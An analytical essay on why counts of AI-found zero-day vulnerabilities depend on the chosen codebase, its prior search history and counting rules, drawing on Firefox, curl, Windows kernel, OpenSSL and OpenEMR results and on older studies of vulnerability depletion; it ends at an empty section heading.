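# How the choice of target codebase affects claims of AI zero-day discovery

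## What a count of zero-days measures

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers didn't intend, such as crash the program, read its memory or run the attacker's own code. People have searched for vulnerabilities for decades by reading code, running automated tests and paying outsiders for reports. Language models now do some of this work, and the companies that build them cite the number of previously unknown vulnerabilities a model has found as evidence of its skill. That number also depends on which code people chose to search and which vulnerabilities earlier searchers had already removed from it.

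Zero-day counts for a single model can vary widely, as two results from spring 2026 show. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that one Firefox release contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, published *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The model's report on curl listed five vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", while Mozilla's engineers thought it "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers.

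These verdicts don't necessarily contradict each other, because a count of finds depends on the codebase and the search effort as well as the model. Firefox and curl differ in size, history and the kinds of mistakes their code is prone to. Mozilla had also built its own system for running models over Firefox file by file, while an outsider with access to the model scanned curl once.

### The units

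A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw unknown to the software's maintainers when somebody finds it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, uses the word in this sense and gives a good reason for counting such flaws: a model cannot have memorised from its training data a bug that nobody had described. In the news, the word often suggests a flaw that attackers are already using. The text of Mozilla's announcement referred to 271 "vulnerabilities", and the security writer Bruce Schneier titled his post about it *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). His headline is correct in the first sense but would mislead in the second, because Mozilla rated none of the 271 "critical", its rating for flaws that are already public or under attack.

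A severity grade is a maintainer's judgement of how urgent a flaw is. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) defines a "high" flaw as one that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. A "moderate" flaw needs unusual steps from the victim, and a "low" one may be only a safe crash. Mozilla assigns the "high" grade based on symptoms and generally does not build an attack to test whether one would work. A "high" grade therefore doesn't show that a bug can be exploited, and a working break-in to Firefox usually requires a chain of several flaws.

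The public catalogue of vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVE records, grew by more than 40,000 entries in 2024 and nearly 50,000 in 2025, according to *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a paper on an automated bug-finding system. The paper's main result is 41 zero-days across 19 open-source projects. Results throughout this field take the same form, referred to here as a headline count. A target is a codebase, or part of one, that a system searches. A more useful measure of a system is its yield, meaning confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of effort, such as a run, a dollar or a line of code. The denominator must cover everything the searchers tried, including the targets and runs that produced nothing. The paper's headline count does not by itself supply that denominator, since 19 could be the number of projects searched or the number in which the system found vulnerabilities.

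### What earlier searches could have caught

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds each input into one entry point of the target, such as an image decoder. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Fuzzing works very well when a harness reaches the faulty code and the generator is likely to produce an input that makes it fail. It finds nothing in code that no harness reaches, and Mozilla acknowledges that some parts of Firefox are harder to fuzz than others, so coverage is uneven. Fuzzing also often misses bugs that require an exact and unlikely input. One of the Firefox bugs appeared only when an HTML table with a particular setting grew past 65,535 rows, and fuzzers missed it for years.

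Many memory errors cause no immediate crash, so testers compile the program with a sanitizer, usually AddressSanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. A sanitizer can only detect errors in code that a test runs. It also does not detect when a program admits a user with forged credentials, because that breaks no memory rule.

Static analysers examine source code without running it and can cover code that no test reaches, but conventional ones look for predefined patterns and raise false alarms. According to Stenberg, newer AI analysers can also detect when a function does not do what its comment describes or departs from the protocol specification it implements. They can also check code for platforms on which the project cannot run its older tools.

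An audit is a review by specialists, often under contract. *cURL Security Assessment* (López, Michaels and Płatek, 2022) describes an audit of curl by the security firm Trail of Bits. Auditors can reason about what code is supposed to do, so they can find logic flaws that never cause a crash. They are limited by time and scope, and their conclusions cover the code as it was when they read it.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports and so directs their attention to whatever pays. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) priced each flaw at the maximum general award in a Microsoft bounty programme, which was $8,000 for a flaw that could give an attacker higher privileges and $500 for one that only crashes the machine. The $500 flaws would probably survive longer in code that bounty hunters have already searched.

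A target's maturity is how thoroughly people and tools have already searched it for bugs, by which methods, and how recently. Two projects can both be accurately described as "audited" and still have had quite different kinds of bugs removed.

### A simple model of yield

A little arithmetic shows what maturity does to a count. Take one bug in a target. Let q be the chance that a single earlier search finds it, and n the number of earlier searches. If those searches are independent of one another, the bug survives them all with probability (1 − q)^n. A new finder who has chance p of spotting the bug will then be the first to find it with probability p(1 − q)^n. Summing over every bug that the code originally contained gives

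expected new finds = Σ p(1 − q)^n

where p and q vary from bug to bug. The formula supposes that maintainers fix whatever searchers report and add no new bugs in the meantime. Real projects fail the second condition every week, but it will do for now.

Suppose a codebase starts with 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones. Finder A has a 0.3 chance of finding each easy bug and a 0.01 chance of finding each hard one. Finder B has the same chance as A of finding each easy bug but a 0.1 chance of finding each hard one, ten times A's. Suppose also that every earlier search of the codebase had A's chances.

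| State of the code | A's expected finds | B's expected finds | B's count divided by A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 31 | 40 | 1.3 |
| After 5 earlier searches | 6.0 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| After 20 earlier searches | 0.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |

In untouched code, A finds 30 easy bugs and one hard one, while B finds 30 easy bugs and 10 hard ones, so their totals are similar at 31 and 40. After twenty searches, almost none of the original hundred easy bugs are left (100 × 0.7^20 ≈ 0.08), but about 82 of the hard bugs remain. Both A and B now find far fewer bugs, but the ratio between their counts is close to B's true tenfold advantage on hard bugs.

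Chance variation strengthens the case for using code that has already been searched. If A and B each make one attempt on unsearched code, the expected gap between them is nine bugs, with a standard deviation of about seven. After twenty searches, the expected gap is a little over seven bugs, with a standard deviation of about three. A single trial on searched code is therefore a more reliable way to distinguish the two finders, even though they find far fewer bugs there.

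Carlini and colleagues make the same argument when they explain why they tested on heavily audited systems. They write that nearly all the trivial bugs in those systems are gone, so the bugs that remain are hard to find. Stenberg's explanation of the curl result also fits the formula. He says the AI tools his project tried before Mythos had "many more and easier bugs to find".

However, a single small count is not enough to infer a finder's skill from the formula. One confirmed bug is about what A should get after twenty searches, but it is also what a much stronger finder would get from code with only a few bugs left. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence. For curl, some evidence arrived within weeks, when Stenberg wrote in his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release. One scan had therefore missed most of the bugs that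 were there to find.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the separation effect in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*. They gave eight AI models 265 past code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability discovered later, and checked whether each model could explain the flaw. They then sorted the flaws by how many of the other seven models found them. On the easy flaws, which six or seven others found, every model but one scored at least 90%. On the contested flaws, which only one to three others found, the top four models scored between 48% and 57% and the remaining four between 5% and 19%. A test using only the easy flaws would have rated seven of the eight models as nearly equal. The parallel with mature code is loose, since Yang and colleagues graded difficulty by the models' own results and had no record of earlier searches. But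 the results do show that bugs nearly every model finds are little help in telling which model is better.

### When the searches share a blind spot

The formula's weak point is its assumption that searches are independent. Running one fuzzer through one harness for twenty nights does not count as twenty independent searches. If the harness never reaches a function, q is zero for every bug in that function, no matter how large n is.

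Software engineers studied the problem long before language models. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues showed in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000) that the value of using several techniques on a program depends on how good each one is and how independent they are of one another. Two mediocre techniques that miss different bugs can together find more bugs than two good ones that miss the same bugs.

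AI models appear to miss the same flaws quite often. In a test by Yang and colleagues, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If each model had missed flaws independently at its own observed rate, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. Yang and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including shared training data, difficult flaws, and errors by the AI judge that graded the answers, but their data cannot show which are responsible. Whatever the reason, the eight models together missed far more flaws than eight independent reviews would have.

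The worked example can be extended to include a blind spot. The codebase now has 50 more bugs that none of the earlier methods could detect, perhaps because they are in code without a harness or because they never cause a crash. A and B cannot detect them either. A new finder, C, uses a new method that finds each of these 50 bugs with probability 0.3. On the original 200 bugs, C has the same chances as A, including only 0.01 on the hard ones.

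After the same twenty searches, the expected number of finds is still 0.8 for A, compared with 8.2 for B and 15.8 for C. C is as weak on hard bugs as A, but its count is nearly double B's because fifteen of its finds were easy for anybody with the new method, which nobody had used before. Anyone who assumed that code this mature had no easy bugs left would wrongly conclude that C is the best of the three at finding hard ones. Once twenty searchers with C's method have been through the code, C's expected count falls below one, while B's is still between six and seven.

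A codebase's maturity is therefore relative to the method used to find bugs in it. In a 1990 passage quoted in testRigor's *The Pesticide Paradox*, the software tester Boris Beizer wrote that every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that it cannot find. "Subtler" is slightly too strong, because the residue is whatever the method misses, and some of those bugs may be easy to find with a different method.

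Kim and colleagues' data show this relativity in a single set of programs. They had seven AI models search twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and gave each model three million output tokens (fragments of words) per component. xAI's Grok 4.7 found 18 bugs in the first million tokens, 6 in the second and 1 in the third, although it submitted 18, 12 and 12 reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43. Someone who saw only Grok's results would have thought the components had almost no bugs left to find by the third million.

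Some of the 271 Firefox bugs may be of the same kind as C's. Mozilla names one likely area, the barrier between the restricted process that displays a web page and the privileged process that runs the browser. It reports that bugs there are notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing and that AI analysis covers that boundary much more fully. Twenty years of fuzzing would have missed most of these bugs, so their age and the browser's reputation are poor guides to how hard they were to find for a model that reads code.

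### How the choice of target moves a count

The target affects the formula only through the list of bugs and the history of searches. Published counts also depend on several other properties of the target, which are easy to confuse because each can turn a small count into a large one.

A count of zero-days depends most basically on how many findable bugs the code contains. In the Windows tests, three of the twelve components, all of which interpret the contents of disk images, supplied 186 of the 248 bugs that the models found (a bug that two models found counts twice). Among functions that at least one model inspected, 33 per thousand had a reported bug traced to them in these three components, compared with 3.2 per thousand in the other nine. The ranking of the models also depended on which components were tested. GPT-6 Sol found 99 bugs in the three disk-image components and Anthropic's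 Claude Opus 5 found 39, but each found 17 in the other nine.

That result runs counter to the worked example, in which the low-yield code was where the finders' results differed. Counts of 17 are small, and Sol's approach of running far more experiments may simply suit disk images. More importantly, low yield alone doesn't prove that a target is mature, because a target can yield few bugs for reasons unrelated to earlier searching.

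A count of zero-days also depends on how many bugs earlier searchers have removed. In *Testing AI for Vulnerability Research*, the security researcher xclow3n describes running one AI pipeline on two libraries for SAML, a standard that lets one website confirm a user's identity to another. In the mature library, the pipeline produced 18 findings, of which one was worth reporting. Most of the others were documented design choices or behaviour that the maintainers regard as intended. In the second library, which has many users but had never received a focused security review, he confirmed 14 vulnerabilities in twenty minutes. He attributes the difference to prior security attention, which probably does lower the count. The size of the difference is less reliable, because there were only two libraries, one person judged both, and "worth reporting" may be a stricter test than "confirmed".

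The count depends partly on the size of the codebase. The scan of curl covered about 178,000 lines and Firefox has millions, so a tool that found bugs at the same rate per line would find many times more in Firefox. But size is only a rough guide to the number of bugs. The Windows component that draws the graphical interface has 24,142 functions and the main file-system driver has 4,463, yet Microsoft's later updates fixed 48 vulnerabilities in each. The seven models together found 6 bugs in the interface component and 51 in the driver.

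Some targets make it easy to confirm a suspected flaw, and only confirmed flaws should enter a count. A memory error in a C program is about the easiest to confirm, because a sanitizer can do it in seconds. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason for concentrating on such errors, and add that all 112 bugs an earlier model had found in Firefox proved genuine. *FuzzingBrain V2* notes that, without an input that triggers the flaw, a security team cannot tell a real vulnerability from an invented one. When there is no crash as evidence, people have to debate whether a reported flaw is real. Three of the model's five claims about curl were rejected because the documentation already described the behaviour, and the team classed a fourth as an ordinary bug. Kim and colleagues counted only flaws that crash the kernel, so a flaw that quietly let the wrong user in would not have counted in any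 of their twelve components.

Projects also differ in how they count vulnerabilities. Mozilla groups the bugs its own teams find, and for the release in question it put 316 of them, including the 271, into three CVE records. It notes that some browser makers issue no records for such bugs. Curl publishes a separate record for each vulnerability, so a comparison by CVE records gives three for Firefox and one for curl. Research groups also need rules for counting. Kim and colleagues treat two reports as the same bug if one minimal fix would repair both. Removing 58 invalid reports and merging duplicates under that rule reduced their 334 reports to 248. Across all their experiments, they claim 146 distinct "0-days", which they define as defects that still crash a Windows version released nine months after the one they searched. That test shows that Microsoft had not fixed the defects, but Microsoft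 may still have known about them.

Finally, the count depends on which targets researchers choose to write about. Suppose that finder A, the weak one, searches ten separate codebases that have each been through twenty earlier searches, with 0.8 expected finds in each. The chance that at least one of the ten yields two or more bugs is about 90%. A write-up of that one success would show more than double A's real yield, even if every statement in it were true. The remedy is to publish the failures too, as xclow3n did with an earlier attempt on twelve XML parsers that produced 53 confirmed bugs but nothing worth reporting. Kim and colleagues likewise list results for every component and model, including the empty cells. In their table, GPT-6 Sol found 38 vulnerabilities in the Windows driver for the ReFS file system and one in the licensing driver, so a report on just one of these drivers would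 have given a very different impression of the model from a report on the other.

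## Whether repeated searching exhausts the bugs

The yield model assumes that each search leaves fewer bugs for the next one. If that is wrong, a high count from an old, much-examined codebase is no more impressive than the same count from a new one. Researchers have tested the assumption for more than twenty years, mostly by checking whether vulnerability reports for a fixed body of code become less frequent over time. Two early studies reached opposite conclusions.

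### A constant rate or a slow decline

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, examined whether the effort to find flaws was making software measurably safer. He used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities, and followed single releases of a program because each release ships with a fixed set of bugs that searchers can use up. He studied Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each. He fitted straight lines and exponential decay curves to the quarterly counts and found no statistically significant decline for any release. The Windows NT counts were so irregular that the exponential fit failed.

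He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities produced a downward curve with a half-life of about two and a half years. But the pooled sample exaggerates depletion, because a bug introduced in 2000 could not have been found at age five by 2003. The decline was slightly slower for severe flaws.

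Rescorla claimed only that he could not rule out a constant rate of reports, which is weaker than showing that the rate does not decline. For Red Hat Linux 7.0, the rate halves in under two years on the best-fitting curve, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate, so the data are compatible with both rapid depletion and no depletion.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's result on the operating system OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If reports weren't declining there, they probably weren't declining anywhere. They also dated bugs more carefully than Rescorla, who had relied on the index's list of affected versions. They read old versions of the source code to find when each flaw first appeared.

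Ozment and Schechter collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 of them already present in version 2.3, the first release in the study. Searchers reported 58 of these old bugs in the first half of the period and 28 in the second (the split omits one bug), a statistically significant drop. They then tried seven models from reliability engineering, which use the timing of past failures to estimate how many faults remain. Only one predicted the data acceptably. By its estimate, reports of old bugs arrived about every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end, and searchers had found 67.6% of the original bugs, which would leave about 40 in the code.

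So there was a decline, but it was slow. Half of the reported old bugs took more than two and a half years to find, and that figure excludes those nobody had yet found. Before version 2.2, the starting point, OpenBSD's developers had audited the code extensively and fixed many vulnerabilities without reporting them. Each of the 87 bugs had therefore either been missed by this specialist audit or entered the code shortly after it.

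The two studies probably disagree partly because Rescorla followed some systems too briefly to detect a decline. The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, and he had about three years of data for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. That explanation doesn't work for Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, which he could follow for about seven years. Perhaps OpenBSD's developers removed bugs faster than other teams.

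Neither study could measure how hard people were looking. A falling count might mean that few bugs remain or that bug hunters have moved on, and a flat count might hide depletion if more people joined the search each year. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) had the same problem in *Software Security Economics* when they looked for diminishing returns in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software. The number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so the count of fixes alone is weak evidence of whether each one was becoming harder to come by.

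Later work on OpenBSD mostly supports a gradual decline. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) first estimated a faster one, but Ozment added a note that the larger dataset showed depletion starting later and running more slowly. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, ending in 2020. It concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Six years after that data ends, Mozilla credited one AI model with 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release. Both findings can be true if Shi and colleagues measured a decline in what searchers of that period could find.

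### New code that nobody knows yet

The model also implies that a finder's count should be highest on untouched code and then fall. Real software often starts with a quiet period instead. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) used a decade of records on open and closed software to measure the time from a version's release to the disclosure of its first four vulnerabilities, and called the quiet period a honeymoon. *Blood in the Water* (Clark, Blaze and Smith) notes that attackers take considerably longer to find the first exploitable flaws than later ones, even though the first are presumably the easiest to find.

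The obvious explanation is that searchers have to learn a program before they can find its bugs. In the model, the chance p of spotting a given bug starts low and rises with familiarity, and for a while that rise outweighs the decline in the number of bugs left to find. Clark and colleagues concluded that properties extrinsic to the software affect the rate of discovery much more than intrinsic ones such as its quality.

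A short list of known vulnerabilities can therefore mean that a target has few vulnerabilities, or that nobody knows the code well enough to find more. The honeymoon should also be shorter for an AI system that can read an unfamiliar codebase in hours, so it would have an unusually large advantage on code that human searchers don't yet know well. No study of the honeymoon effect has tested this, since the published work predates language models.

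A bug's age is also ambiguous, since an old bug may have been hard to find or few people may have looked for it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last about four years on average, from roughly two years in Chromium to seven in OpenSSL.

### What fuzzing uses up

Fuzzing shows depletion more clearly than public reports do, because researchers can measure the effort. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how a fuzzer's results change with the number of machines running it, using nearly three hundred open-source programs. They found that finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, but the number of machines needed to find more bugs in the same time grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs.

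Suppose, for example, that one machine tries 100 million inputs a day on a program. One input in 100 million triggers the program's first bug, and each later bug is half as likely to be triggered as the one before. A single machine will hit the first bug about once a day. Hitting the tenth bug that often takes 512 machines, and hitting the twentieth takes more than 500,000. Meanwhile, the 512 machines will rediscover the first bug about every three minutes.

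When this fuzzer produces a burst of finds and then almost nothing, it has run out of bugs it can reach with a practical amount of effort. The series of bugs could still go on indefinitely, although a team watching the finds drop off might reasonably decide that the program was nearly free of bugs.

OSS-Fuzz shows a similar pattern on real projects, but developers keep adding code, which complicates it. *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021) examined about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bug reports. A newly enrolled project typically got two or three reports a day at first, and later a steady three or four a week. The chance that a report concerned a recent code change rose from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred. By then the fuzzers had found most of what they could in the old code, and the steady rate came mostly from newly introduced bugs.

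*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) found that many projects have quiet stretches broken by large spikes in the number of bugs. A new harness would produce such a spike, so years of enrolment in OSS-Fuzz are good evidence of depletion only for the code that the harnesses reach.

### The surge of 2026

None of these studies included a new method that could read code and reason about it. In *SoK*, a preprint from November 2026, Lbath, Suri and colleagues looked for the effect of such methods in public records. They counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties such as outside researchers and bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and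 colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI searching so far.

Their measurement of old bugs is the most relevant to depletion. Among bugs whose vulnerable code they could date, those at least ten years old and rated high or critical were reported at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate between July and October 2026. This should not have happened if earlier searches had already found all the bugs in old code.

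However, most of the increase follows the general rise in records, and the share of old bugs among the dated records grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most records for the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of the others, so the measurement covers a small and unrepresentative part of all software. Also, a ten-year-old bug is evidence about earlier searches only if somebody searched that code during those ten years.

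It is also hard to say how much of the surge is due to AI. From January to October 2026, only 2,290 records named an AI system as the finder, and their share of each quarter's total was between 2.4% and 2.8%. The true share is surely higher, since most records name no tool, but nobody knows how much higher. The number of people searching also rose. Among records that credit a finder, the number of distinct finders rose 2.6-fold while the number of records rose 2.1-fold, and 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one before. Without a measure of effort, we can't tell from a change in the count how much harder or easier the bugs have become to find, which is the same problem Rescorla had in 2003.

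The model's assumption that maintainers fix what searchers report was roughly true for OSS-Fuzz, where developers had fixed 71% of reports within 90 days, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues collected. It has been much less true of reports that AI companies send to outside projects in bulk. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of 1,871 Anthropic reports that a security firm had reviewed first, and 5% of 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. Some of those reports were recent, so the shares will probably rise. Meanwhile, a second AI system searching the same projects will find many of the same bugs. These are no longer zero-days, because the maintainers know about them, but an outside team can't easily check that while the reports are private.

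### Sparse or plentiful

People who expect the surge to pass and people who expect it to continue disagree about how many vulnerabilities there are. Lbath and colleagues explain the dispute using a distinction between sparse and plentiful vulnerabilities from a 2014 essay by Bruce Schneier. If vulnerabilities are sparse, AI systems will search existing code, maintainers will fix the vulnerabilities they find, and the count will fall. If they are plentiful, fixing them one at a time hardly changes the number left. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion yet in the code they could date.

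The first AI sweep of a codebase cannot settle this. Imagine two codebases, one with 50 bugs that a model has a 0.3 chance of finding in each sweep, and another with 5,000 bugs that it has a 0.003 chance of finding. Suppose that maintainers fix everything the model reports and add no new code. The expected counts are:

| Sweep by the same model | 50 bugs, chance 0.3 each | 5,000 bugs, chance 0.003 each |
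| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| Fifth | 3.6 | 14.8 |
| Tenth | 0.6 | 14.6 |

The first sweep reports the same number of bugs in both codebases. By the fifth, the first codebase has few bugs left that this model can find, while the second has almost as many as it did at the start.

A quicker test is to run two sweeps over the same version of the code and count the bugs they share. In the first codebase, the second sweep would find four or five of the original 15 again, while in the second codebase it would probably find none. Rescorla made the same connection when he argued that if searching doesn't deplete the bugs, the chance that two people find the same one must be very small.

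Evidence on how often different searchers find the same bugs is mixed. A 2017 RAND report, cited by Lbath and colleagues, estimated that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which suggests that bugs are plentiful. But three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in autumn 2026, and Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Overlap between AI systems is a somewhat unreliable measure of how many bugs remain, though. Yang and colleagues' test showed that models tend to miss the same flaws, and they may well find the same ones too. Two similar models could keep finding the same few dozen bugs in a program that contains thousands of others.

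Rescorla suggested that some vulnerabilities are obvious enough for several people to find, while searching barely reduces the large number that remain. This mixture fits most of the later evidence better than either extreme. It would explain both the early burst of bugs in OSS-Fuzz projects and the long tail that Böhme and Falk encountered. It also allows for a new method to restart the process by making some hard bugs easy to find, and the old bugs that surfaced in 2026 look like the result of such a reset. The evidence for the reset is only suggestive, because the number of searchers grew at the same time.

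On this account, a second sweep by the same model, at the same effort, should find noticeably fewer bugs in the old code, but not close to zero. A substantially better model could match or beat the first count, but that would show only that it can find bugs the first model couldn't. If vulnerabilities are plentiful even for a single method, the same model should find about as many on every pass, with little overlap between passes. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario closer to the first case, in which the surge peaks and then declines with a half-life of 10 to 24 months. They based it partly on how finds changed after earlier audits and fuzzing, so it assumes that AI searching will follow the same course.

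Most published scans aren't controlled carefully enough to tell these possibilities apart. The second scan has to use the same model and budget as the first, and the count has to exclude bugs in code written since then, as Ozment and Schechter did when they separated OpenBSD's original bugs from later ones. Several AI tools have searched curl in turn, but even that doesn't quite provide this test, because the method changed with each tool.

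## Little-reviewed projects compared with OpenSSL

Measuring how much a target contributes to a vulnerability count would ideally involve running the same system with the same budget on two codebases with different histories. The security company AISLE came fairly close to this in the winter of 2025–26, when it ran its AI analyser on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and on OpenEMR, an open-source application that clinics use to keep patients' records. AISLE says it used the same analyser on both, and claims 20 CVE records in OpenSSL and 38 in OpenEMR.

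AISLE sells this analyser, and its announcements about the two projects omit the number of runs, the cost, the size of the code and the number of reports that maintainers rejected. They also don't name any project where the analyser found nothing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the budgets were the same or calculate a yield for either target, but they can compare the bugs.

| | OpenSSL | OpenEMR |
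| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of software | Cryptographic library, mostly in C | Web application, mostly in PHP |
| Period of AISLE's search | August 2025 to March 2026 | Mid-December 2025 to March 2026 |
| CVE records claimed | 20 | 38 |
| Severity | 1 high, 3 moderate, 16 low | 3 critical, 15 high, 20 medium |
| Kinds of flaw | 8 bad memory reads or writes, 8 invalid-pointer crashes, 4 others | 24 access-control flaws, 9 cross-site scripting flaws, 5 others |
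| Earlier searches | Decades of expert review, fuzzing through OSS-Fuzz | A 2018 audit with 23 findings, regular outside reports |

OpenEMR produced about eleven CVE records a month and OpenSSL fewer than three, which fits the yield model's prediction that less-searched targets produce more findings. But AISLE may have used far more computing time on one project than on the other, so we can conclude little from the size of the gap.

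OpenEMR has also had more review than the label "little-reviewed" suggests. Project Insecurity audited it in 2018, and SecurityWeek notes that researchers regularly find critical flaws in it. AISLE says its 38 findings made up more than half of the security advisories that OpenEMR published on GitHub in the quarter, so other people were finding flaws there at the same time. OpenEMR 8.0 holds a US federal certification that covers privacy and security criteria, but the certification evidently didn't involve a thorough search for bugs, because AISLE's list includes a page that disclosed patients' identities without requiring a login.

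AISLE compares the 38 vulnerabilities it found with the 23 that a human team found in 2018 through an "extended research effort". The two searches covered versions of the program eight years apart, and neither count comes with a measure of effort, so the comparison can't show which searcher was better.

AISLE (2026) called all 38 vulnerabilities "critical" in the headline of a press release, but it gave that rating to two of them in the text and to three in its full list.

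### Checking the OpenSSL claim

For each batch of vulnerabilities, OpenSSL publishes an advisory that lists who reported each one and usually when they reported it. These advisories largely support AISLE's figure.

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, described the first finds in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (2025). FreeBSD (2025), an operating system project that ships OpenSSL, credits him with all three flaws from September 2025. The *OpenSSL Security Advisory* of 27 January 2026 (Mraz, 2026) lists twelve more, all reported by AISLE staff. OpenSSL (2026) credits AISLE with five of the seven flaws in its April advisory, bringing AISLE's total to 20.

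However, OpenSSL's maintainers already knew about two of those five from other people's reports. Five other parties reported one flaw between 13 February and 27 March, before AISLE did on 30 March. AISLE was third to report the other, on the same day. Going by report dates, AISLE therefore found 18 zero-days.

In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort says that others "independently reported" these two flaws but omits that they did so earlier. He is much more precise about a different flaw, which Anthropic reported 63 days after AISLE.

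The advisories also don't establish that an AI system found the bugs. They credit named employees, and only AISLE knows how much those employees filtered or corrected the analyser's output before sending it. The maintainers praised the quality of the reports and used AISLE's fixes for half of the 20 flaws, which is good evidence of the company's overall competence.

### Twelve out of twelve

The best-known figure from this work comes from AISLE, which announced that it had found all 12 of the vulnerabilities fixed in OpenSSL's January release. A share like this, unlike a count or a yield, depends on what everyone else reported in the same period. If only one vulnerability is reported in a quarter, whoever reported it found 100% of that quarter's vulnerabilities, even if the flaw was trivial.

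Such a share can change quickly, as later advisories show. The table adds OpenSSL's June advisory and the one Mraz sent on 25 August.

| Advisory | Vulnerabilities | Credited to AISLE | AISLE reported first | Reported by more than one party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
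| August 2026 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

AISLE's share fell from 100% to zero in seven months. A more likely cause than a worse analyser is that many more people started searching OpenSSL. There is no reason to think the analyser declined. In January, only one of the twelve flaws had a second, independent reporter, while 13 of the next 34 did. Anthropic's staff were among the reporters of seven of the 18 flaws in June. AISLE may also have moved its effort to other projects, or already found most of the flaws its method could detect in OpenSSL. Without a record of its effort, outsiders can't tell which.

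The share also doesn't count bugs that nobody had found yet. Of the 34 vulnerabilities in the three later advisories, 33 affect the 3.6 branch or older ones, which already existed in January. If all 33 were in the code by then, it contained at least 45 vulnerabilities when AISLE had "12 out of 12". AISLE had reported at most a third of them, counting the twelve in the release and three that OpenSSL was still working on. A third is still a strong result for one small company searching such a well-known library, but it would mean that many more bugs were left than a reader might infer from "12 out of 12".

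AISLE's score depends heavily on the maintainers' schedule. AISLE reported those three unreleased flaws on 6 and 8 January, and OpenSSL fixed them in April. Two other flaws that AISLE reported on 8 January were fixed in the January release. If OpenSSL had fixed all five in January, AISLE would have scored 15 out of 15 in that release and two out of four in April. Other people had reported those two April flaws before AISLE did.

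The choice of period also changes the denominator. AISLE's "three of four" counted the CVE records assigned to OpenSSL in 2025 up to October, although the September advisory contained only three flaws. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later figure, 13 of the 14 records assigned in 2025. For April, AISLE counts the seven flaws in the advisory, but *OpenSSL 3.6.2 lands with eight CVE fixes* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists an eighth that the same release fixed. None of these figures is wrong, but a company that can choose among them afterwards will tend to publish the highest.

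A share of published vulnerabilities also leaves out bugs caught before release. AISLE says OpenSSL fixed six such bugs on its advice, and these never received CVE records. OpenSSL's maintainers now use the analyser on proposed code changes, and OpenEMR added it to code review in April 2026. If it works well, AISLE will have fewer vulnerabilities to announce in later releases of both projects.

### Missing access checks and memory errors

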